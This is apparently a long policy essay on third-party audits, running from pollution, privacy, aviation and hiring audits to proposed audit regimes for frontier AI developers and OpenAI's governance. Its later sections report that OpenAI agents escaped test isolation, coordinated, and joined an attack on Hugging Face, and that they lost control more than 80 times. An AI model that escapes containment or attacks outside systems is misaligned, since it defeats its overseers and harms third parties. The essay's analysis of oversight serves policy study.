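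Gray notes that the public versions of the assessments don't appear to cover where personal data goes after it is collected, or whether users understood what they had agreed to. Google's first assessment doesn't mention a case the FTC was bringing over Google's tracking of Safari users, though the assessment covered the same period. Gray thinks these omissions matter because most privacy cases begin with something the company overlooked. Management cannot make an assertion about a problem it hasn't noticed, and it can leave out a problem it has noticed.

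Gray worked from heavily redacted documents and had not seen the contracts between the companies and their assessors, so some of the missing analysis may be in the redacted passages. But Facebook's assessor did state that Facebook's management had developed the assessment criteria. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also distinguishes between an audit against outside criteria and an assessment against the company's own.

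Whether Facebook captured the order is less clear than the outcome suggests. Its officials chose the assessor and wrote the criteria, and the clean reports were useful to them, so there is good evidence of steering and benefit. Partial adoption is harder to show. The order required procedures "generally accepted in the profession", and an attestation qualifies. In 2011 an FTC official told a journalist that the agency did not want an auditor who would just rubber-stamp a company's procedures, and in 2012 another said that auditors would make sure companies kept the commitments in their privacy policies. But the order did not require that much. The FTC may simply have drafted a weak order, which Facebook followed.

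#### The 2019 order

In July 2019 the FTC announced a new settlement with Facebook that included a $5 billion penalty. The Department of Justice, which brought the case, alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order in several ways, including by misleading users about how to keep their data from the developers of apps their friends used. Without the settlement, the 2012 order would have run unchanged until 2032, according to the U.S. District Court's April 2020 *US v Facebook Opinion Approving Deal*.

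The new order addressed Gray's main complaint. The assessor has to gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and it "must not rely primarily" on what management asserts, the FTC said when announcing the settlement. Facebook may not mislead the assessor and, according to an FTC fact sheet, must hand over all relevant privacy information and report incidents to both the assessor and the FTC. The assessor meets a committee of independent directors without management present. Facebook still selects the assessor, JD Supra notes, but the FTC must approve the choice and can now remove an assessor.

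The change seems to have made a difference. In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and it cited them when it proposed tightening the order again. Meta, Facebook's parent company, fought the proposal in court. One critical assessment after three clean ones is encouraging, but several things had changed at once, as in Gujarat, and the company was also under far closer scrutiny. Unlike in Gujarat, the company still chose and paid its assessor. This suggests that an assessor hired by the company it examines can deliver bad news if it has to do its own testing and someone other than the company can dismiss the assessor.

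### How the questions shrink before an assessor arrives

Even an assessor who does her own testing starts from the company's idea of what privacy requires. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff at technology companies to find out where that idea comes from. He presents the results in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and the book *Industry Unbound* (2021).

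Many of the engineers Waldman spoke to thought of privacy as encryption, or as giving users a notice to read. Some said they seldom dealt with the privacy team while designing a product. A chief privacy officer might speak sincerely about respecting users' expectations, but by the time that aim reached a design team, it could have become a form to fill in before launch. Vendors sell software that produces these forms based on their own reading of the law. Waldman sees this as legal endogeneity in privacy law, since a company can point to its forms, training and policies as proof that it obeys.

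This account doesn't require anyone to plan anything. A lawyer who turns a vague duty into a checklist may only be trying to help an engineer with a deadline. But Waldman also describes companies that encouraged the narrow reading, for instance by keeping privacy staff out of design decisions. Managers who did that to protect a product that depended on collecting data were steering. In other cases, the same checklist could be ordinary decoupling.

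Earlier interviews had given a more hopeful picture. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), found that leading privacy officers in the United States had gone beyond the letter of the law and won real influence in their companies. Both accounts may be right, because Bamberger and Mulligan spoke mainly to the heads of privacy departments, while Waldman spoke to many people who wrote the code. Neither set of interviews was a random sample, so we can't tell from them how common each kind of company is.

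### Aircraft, hiring tools and online platforms

#### Safety certification at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. They act on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers. Because the assessors are insiders, this is not a third-party mandate, but it is an example of assessors who depend completely on the company. The FAA says it lacks the capacity to do this work itself. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

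In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed their noses down. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that conflicts of interest were built into the system by which the FAA delegates certification work to Boeing's own employees. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who did this work had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress then made it illegal to interfere with these employees' certification work and gave the FAA a say in who is chosen to do it.

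Pressure continued at least until early 2024. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed one of these certifiers to sign off a 737 MAX even though the certifier had found that it did not meet the standards. The certifier had evidently resisted. Earlier that year the FAA had renewed Boeing's authority for three years. Two weeks after proposing the fines, it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This gives the FAA something like a back-check, because its inspectors can compare what they find with what Boeing's staff find.

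#### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to screen applicants to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 20 percent of women and 40 percent of men, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool that scores 0.5, although the figure might help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

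The employer also decides whether the law applies, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, but some may not use such tools, or may have decided that a recruiter who glances at the score is making the decision. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

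The city's consumer protection department could find out, but it has mostly waited for complaints. In a December 2025 review of the department's enforcement, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that it had received two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, three-quarters went to the wrong place. Applicants also have trouble complaining because they may never learn that software rejected them.

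#### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the Union to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit must cover all the main duties in the law, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to public health, elections and children. The auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. A platform that gets anything other than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain what it will change, or why it won't. It must then publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential passages.

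The first audit reports appeared in late 2024 and a second round followed a year later. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits. Not every opinion was favourable, whereas those in Facebook's reports under the 2012 order were. But some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was then investigating, which were the ones the public most wanted to know about. Nobody had settled how much a platform must reduce a risk to elections, either, so an auditor may have to use the platform's own definition of success.

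The Commission can act against a platform without an audit. It opened an investigation of X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, before the first audits existed, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers. These powers give platforms more reason to take a critical audit seriously.

#### The schemes side by side

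| Scheme | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who sees the result | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old audits | The plant | The plant | The regulations | The plant and the regulator | Closure or a fine in law, but the regulator distrusted the reports |
| Gujarat, treatment group | A lottery | A central pool | The regulations | The plant and the regulator | Severe penalties, mainly for the worst polluters |
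| Facebook, 2012 order | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook | Facebook's management | The FTC, and the public in redacted form | No visible response to the 2013 caveat |
| Facebook, 2019 order | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook | The order, with the assessor's own tests | Independent directors and the FTC | The FTC proposed stricter terms |
| Boeing | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | FAA standards | Boeing and the FAA | The FAA can fine or take back the work |
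| New York hiring tools | The employer or the tool's seller | The employer or the tool's seller | City rules | The public, if the employer publishes | Nothing under this law |
| EU platforms | The platform | The platform | EU law, partly through the platform's definitions | The Commission and the public | A written response, and possibly an investigation |

### Whether these are just the failures

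Third-party checks may look worse in the literature than they are in practice if scholars study schemes only after they go wrong and don't write about the thousands of uneventful audits. Facebook and Boeing are famous because of what happened to them. Gujarat is a better sample, since the experiment included every eligible plant the researchers could identify in two regions. But it wasn't a neutral choice, because regulators, auditors and plants had all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable, which is partly why the regulator wanted help.

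The objection fails because outside checks also succeeded in Gujarat. The same audit firms, checking the same kind of plant under the same pollution limits, filed 80 percent fewer false reports once the terms of their work changed. The most likely explanation is that auditors' income no longer depended on pleasing the companies they audited, and that someone might measure the same chimney again. The failures therefore suggest that the usual terms are bad, not that outside checks are useless.

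A check can still be reliable when the company pays for it. In *Kosher* (2013), the legal scholar Timothy Lytton describes how food companies in the United States hire private agencies to certify that their products meet Jewish dietary law. Fraud was widespread early in the twentieth century, when many individual rabbis and butchers vouched for meat. Lytton considers today's system largely reliable because the agencies depend on one another. If one agency certifies a biscuit made with oil that another agency certified, it has a reason to check the other agency's work and can refuse its approvals if that work is careless. Customers who keep kosher also report mistakes. In the market he describes, an assessor loses more by being lenient than by annoying a client. His evidence is historical and has no back-checks, so it is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

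In both places, somebody other than the client could discover a bad assessment and penalise the assessor. That is easier with smoke and cooking oil than with a privacy programme. A college technician can repeat a smoke reading ten days later with the same equipment, and a large difference would need explaining. But two competent assessors could disagree about the same privacy programme without either having done anything wrong. Regulators can make privacy assessments easier to check by asking for tests that a second person could repeat, such as checking whether an app can still collect data about a user's friends.

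## What third-party mandates require of AI developers

Safety checks on AI models are also hard to repeat. Even so, in 2026 American lawmakers began to write rules for outside checks on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. By December 2026, Illinois had a law requiring such checks, California had laws on who may carry them out, and Congress had a bill. Five developers and the chip maker Nvidia had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. A European Union code of practice calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models.

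### Illinois requires audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, and that Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year. The audit requirement starts in 2028.

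The law covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. Each must write a "frontier AI framework", which is a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and then publish it, follow it and update it yearly. An official analysis of a Californian bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), summarises what the Illinois auditor must report:

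- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them
- how good the developer's internal controls are, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have real power
- who did the audit, what methods and information they used, and any conflicts of interest

The developer writes the framework, so it decides much of what the auditor checks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its usefulness to someone building a biological weapon, but doesn't say what result would stop a release. The auditor could confirm that the tests took place and file a clean report on a dangerous model. Facebook's management had similar control over its privacy assessments. The Illinois auditor has somewhat more to assess, since the law lists the subjects a framework must cover and requires a separate judgement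 of internal controls.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the fee must not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the auditor still wants to be hired again. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year, and the auditor expects four more years of work after a friendly report but only one after a harsh one. This year's fee is the same either way, but the harsh report would cost the auditor $6 million in later fees.

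The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. State officials can read the full report, but the public gets only a high-level summary. The developer must publish this summary within 30 days, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026), and fines for breaking the law run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. Developers probably have more to fear from the state's Attorney General holding a signed report that lists their deviations, which gives them another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

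The law also sets few qualifications for auditors. James and Chase Malackowski point out in a Korea Times opinion piece that it creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for them. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but would have to add expertise in AI. Specialised evaluation groups have that expertise, but they mostly test models, and many have research relationships with developers. The Malackowskis think the law forbids such relationships. That may be too strict a reading, because the ban covers financial interests, and a research project need not create one. The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from the formal profession they call for.

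### California regulates the auditors

California's two auditor laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, set rules for auditors, but neither requires an AI company to have an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must have no interests that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not audit its own work. It also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the client within the past 12 months. Its report must name anything it could not assess and any material gaps in its access. This disclosure would have been useful in Facebook's case. But the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require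 anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

The law treats accounting firms separately. If they follow their profession's own standards, it deems them to have met its requirements on independence and report content. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The profession's long experience of disciplining auditors is a fair reason for the exemption, but PwC had followed professional standards when it gave Facebook's privacy controls a clean report.

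SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. An auditor with proven expertise in AI risk can apply to become an "independent verification organization", or IVO. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result. The state can suspend or end an IVO's designation for reasons including conflicts of interest. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the company's having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If they do, companies will have a reason to buy audits, but a lenient audit might help them in court nearly as much as a strict one.

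Governor Gavin Newsom sped up both laws on 18 September with Executive Order N-9-26. The criteria for IVOs are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028, and the registry must open during 2027. The order also asked a group of experts to consider measures the laws had left out. One was embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside the company with some of the access employees have.

### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

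The FRONTIER Act, a bill sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits of the largest AI companies nationwide. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This is a harder test than the one in Illinois, because a company could follow its protocols perfectly and still fail the audit. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

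The same two sponsors had published a more detailed discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. A federal centre would license IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules, and revoke the licences of those that broke them. Twice a year, a large developer would have to hire a licensed IVO to verify its compliance and judge whether its framework was adequate. The IVO would see unredacted documents and could question staff. The centre would receive the results, refer problems to the Attorney General, and publish only aggregate findings.

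On 29 September President Trump signed a one-page accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review describes four layers of control:

1. internal controls over what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
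4. an independent committee of the board that reads both sets of reports and makes sure problems are fixed

A company faces no consequences for ignoring the accord. The accord doesn't define independence, specify what an auditor must test, or require anyone to publish the findings. A company could hire a friendly consultant, keep the report secret and still truthfully say that it had met its commitment. It would be hard to criticize that company for complying only in form, because the accord requires little more than that.

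The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord suggests that lawmakers may later turn its steps into law. If they do, the companies may already have written the standards. Courts similarly came to accept employers' own grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment. The state laws carry some of the same risk. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AB 1405 refers to widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. Few such standards exist yet for frontier AI, so the first audits will strongly influence what counts as normal.

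### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

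Under the safety chapter, signatories should have qualified outside evaluators test their models, in addition to testing them in-house. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be at least as risky but still acceptably safe, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also gives developers a reason to offer terms that good evaluators will refuse. To detect this, the European Commission, which has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026, would have to examine what the developer had offered.

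### The texts compared

The discussion draft represents the federal proposals here because it is specific about the arrangements. "Open" means that a text does not settle the point.

| Text and status | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | The developer | The developer, but not by result | All materials reasonably necessary | A summary by the developer; the state can see the report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
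| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws, but no duty to have an audit) | The company | The company; for IVOs, not by result | Open, but a registered auditor must report gaps | Open; the report goes to the company | Auditors can lose their registration or designation |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer, among licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Aggregate findings only | Referral to the Attorney General |
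| White House Accord (voluntary) | Open, so in practice the developer | Open | Open | Open | None |
| EU code of practice (voluntary, linked to a binding law) | The developer | Open | Adequate for the evaluation | Reports go to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed | Fines under the AI Act |

All of these texts let the company choose its assessor. The package of reforms that worked in Gujarat included taking that choice away. The federal draft comes closest to this, since licensing can at least exclude unqualified or compromised firms.

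### What researchers propose

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out much stricter terms. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
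- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information, so that it depends less on the company's word and can assess risks across the company.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The scale would make it harder to pass off a light check as a thorough one. A developer that announced a "successful independent audit" would have to say that the audit was level 1, and readers would know that the auditor had relied largely on the developer's own claims.

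To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the company's. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, since a conclusion about a model can become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

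They treat payment by the audited company as a problem that needs urgent work, but they don't settle on a replacement. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that companies and governments should pay into a common fund. Otherwise, she said, AI audits could repeat the failure of bond ratings before 2008, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Even with a common fund, auditors could still lose fees over a harsh report if the developer decided who got the work.

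Several of the paper's contributors work for groups that would carry out or support such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical problems better than most people, and their organisations would gain from the demand a mandate creates. But some of those organisations would lose clients under stricter independence rules, so self-interest does not explain everything the contributors ask for.

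AEF-1, a narrower standard from an alliance of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. Such a standard can give evaluators more bargaining power, because a developer that rejects one group's terms will get the same terms from the next. This works only while the groups all keep to the standard, and a newcomer could win business by asking for less. In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards of this kind. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff.

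Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, argues instead that strong legal requirements prevent testing for show. Both could be right about different companies. A developer that already wanted scrutiny might become more guarded under a mandate, while one that didn't want scrutiny would have none without a mandate.

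### What California's expert panel recommended

The experts Newsom appointed in September reported on 18 November. Random Lengths News lists four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive, and the scholars Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Their plan is 85 pages long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, and one of its aims is to ensure that audits assess risks accurately instead of becoming regulatory theatre.

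The panel would make independent testing compulsory at every stage, from training a model to deploying it. The state would set the baseline standards, not the companies. CalMatters reports the other main proposals on auditing and disclosure:

- The state should license auditors and be able to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill.
- It should consider assigning auditors to evaluations itself, so that companies no longer hire their own.
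- Whistleblower protection should extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers should report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

The proposal on assignment addresses the main gap in the existing laws, but it is the most tentative, since the panel asks the state only to consider it. A month earlier, Rif Saurous of METR had testified in the California Senate that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that they would be asked back. Licensing allows auditors to be punished for giving in to that pressure, but only if this is detected. If the state assigned auditors to developers, most of the pressure would disappear.

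Wider whistleblower protection would help reveal what a developer leaves out of an audit. A contractor who prepared the files may know what is missing, and a former employee has less to lose by talking. AB 1405 already protects an auditor's staff if they report that the auditor has broken the rules. The panel's proposal would also protect more of the people who know what happened on the developer's side.

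The panel also recommended giving the state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and to limit the use of AI to design new AI. All of its recommendations are advisory, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until they returned on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will sign or veto any that pass. He has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. In his statement, as quoted by CalMatters, he doesn't say who should choose the auditors.

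### Influence over the drafting

AI companies know far more about their models than legislators do, which gives them good opportunities for statutory capture, the kind that happens while officials are still writing a rule. Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts about this kind of capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy, 10 named influence over academics, and 9 named information management. These are opinions about how influence might work, and they predate all the laws described here.

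Requirements for outside assessment fared poorly in California's legislature before 2026. The Assembly committee lists four AI bills that lost an audit requirement during the legislative process. One was SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI. An earlier version would have required an outside auditor to check each large developer every year and send the results to the Attorney General. The two auditor laws also changed a good deal.

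| Bill | Earlier version | Enacted version | Effect on outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yearly independent audit | No audit | Weaker |
| SB 813 | Certification could shield developers from liability | An audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive | Stronger |
| SB 813 | A state commission sets safety standards for AI systems | A state agency sets criteria for auditors | Probably weaker |
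| AB 1405 | No job with the client for 12 months after an audit | No job with the client while taking part in the audit | Weaker |
| AB 1405 | Procedures detailed enough for a third party to judge | References to the standards used | Weaker |
| AB 1405 | No duty to report the limits of an audit | Limits and gaps in access must appear in the report | Stronger |

Industry groups had asked for some of this. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it, arguing that a seven-member commission could not master so many fields. TechNet, a trade association, objected to the two tiers of standards the commission would have set. The final law drops both and instead requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These rivals may expose each other's weak practices, or they may find that they all prefer a low standard.

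The evidence does not establish that industry dictated the changes. The committee's staff shared some of the worry about the commission's capacity and suggested folding the commission into an existing agency. Developers would surely have liked to keep the early protection from liability, described in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, but they lost it. AB 1405 became law even though TechNet, the Chamber and two other groups opposed it, as did the software industry in the Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The joint letter had asked for certified professionals bound by established standards, which resembles the treatment that accountants received. It had also asked for a duty of confidentiality, but the enacted version dropped the explicit duty that an earlier draft contained.

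If legislators knew what each amendment would do, the result is an honest compromise, and nothing in the published versions shows that a company misled them.

Individual developers have been more supportive of these mandates than their trade associations. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, which passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI also supports the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, though it has not endorsed the whole bill. Anthropic said in 2024 that a testing regime should develop gradually through trial and error. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block unsafe models.

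These companies may have accepted that they need checking. Their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, and customers and governments may not trust them without outside confirmation. Anthropic has also asked for more than Illinois requires. In its proposal, evaluators would publish their own reviews, including disagreements with the company, and governments could fund the evaluators directly or through a pool. A company that only wanted a harmless audit would have little reason to suggest giving up control over payment and publication.

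Alternatively, companies may support audits in order to shape them. Illinois lets the developer write the framework, choose the auditor and summarise the findings, so a company can easily welcome such a law. Supporting it also gets the company into legislators' discussions of harsher measures. Even Anthropic's evaluators would start from the developer's own risk report, and they could not disclose confidential details such as a model's size or design. Companies that operate in many states also have an ordinary commercial reason to want one national rule, whatever its audit requirements.

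A company can have both motives. The test used for the engineer who feared blackouts would help to tell them apart, and state assignment of auditors is the clearest provision to apply it to. Anthropic said publicly that the California panel's report moved the conversation on independent evaluation forward, which doesn't commit the company either way.

Public endorsements also reveal little about what companies asked for in private. The Illinois bill had been idle for a year when its sponsors revived it in May 2026. They filed the first amendment on 11 May, the Senate adopted all four amendments on the day it voted, and the bill had passed both houses by 29 May. To find out whether anyone influenced the bill, an investigator would need the companies' comments on each amendment.

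## How outside assessment has worked inside AI companies

Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so nobody knows yet how developers will treat the auditors. But two states have already set governance terms for one developer. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit had controlled the business until then, and OpenAI needed approval for the change from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They made their approval conditional on 20 concessions, much as lenders attach conditions to loans.

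### The 2025 concessions

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reviewed how far OpenAI had complied. The group regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, though it gives OpenAI credit in several places. By its account, the most important terms were these:

- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh stockholders' financial interests.
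- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the corporation develops and releases models, and it can demand precautions or stop a release.
- The corporation gives the nonprofit the resources and staff it reasonably needs.
- Within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board.
- The corporation reports publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.

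The committee has used its powers. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information had also held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. These delays suggest the committee doesn't exist only for show. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever stopped something the executives badly wanted.

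The committee is less independent than the terms suggest. Apart from Kolter, the same people sit on the nonprofit's board and the corporation's. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director for the nonprofit alone. By September it had appointed two new directors, but it put them on both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them, although it has hired people to work on grants. The nonprofit also owns a stake in the corporation worth close to $200 billion, so it gets richer as the company it oversees grows. Directors have to ignore this financial interest when they decide on safety, but outsiders can't see whether they do.

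These arrangements faced a severe challenge in July 2026. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, found a way to communicate during tests that should have kept them apart. Some 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee has no staff of its own, so it probably depends on executives for such information.

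OpenAI has also changed what it can be punished for. Its main policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release is the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for violating this second document, but it promises less there. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to working with third parties on evaluations, while in the newer document it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack, which the newer document mostly doesn't cover.

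If a company can be fined for breaking commitments it wrote itself, it has a reason to keep them modest. Any careful lawyer would advise that, whether or not a faction wanted weaker safety rules. Some of the other gaps may also have innocent causes. In September the annual report and the extra director were not yet due, and the nonprofit may have been slow to hire. The record supports a finding of partial adoption, but there is little evidence about who steered it.

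### The California lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and its opening paragraphs do not mention the 2025 memorandum. If the state had accused OpenAI of breaking the concessions, a court might have had to decide what they require. The complaint names as defendants both the corporation and the nonprofit, which the state had entrusted with oversight a year earlier.

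The state may have chosen these laws because the evidence is easier to get. To show that directors had weighed profit against safety, it would need evidence of what happened in their meetings, while a claim that OpenAI misled the public can start from what OpenAI published. The complaint alleges that the company assured people it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

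Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Without those details, it is hard to say how serious the 80 incidents were.

These are the state's allegations, made "based on information and belief", and it has yet to prove them. OpenAI says it discovered that its agents were responsible for the summer's incident only after hearing from Hugging Face. It has called the incident a possible "warning shot" about losing control of AI. In August it announced new safeguards, a revision of the Preparedness Framework and steps to slow its training, and it could cite these as evidence that it took the problem seriously.

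If the obstruction claim is accurate, a state with subpoena powers saw less than the outside researchers OpenAI let in voluntarily that summer. The company had some control over what those researchers published but has much less over what a prosecutor does with a document.

### From pledge to contract

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow AI progress. The first step in his plan was to embed outside evaluators in the companies. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do this too, and promised "employee-like access". Evaluators with that access can watch a model being trained, ask staff to explain their decisions, and test the finished model.

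Six days later the evaluators' open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asked for at least five things:

1. **Independence.** The developer doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and doesn't tie any payment to its findings.
2. **Several evaluators.** The developer admits more than one organisation and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
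3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, evidence and terms of access. The developer can redact only for limited reasons and a limited time.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators keep their funding, and face no vindictive lawsuits, if they reach unflattering conclusions.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get what senior employees doing similar risk work get, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The main exception is sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

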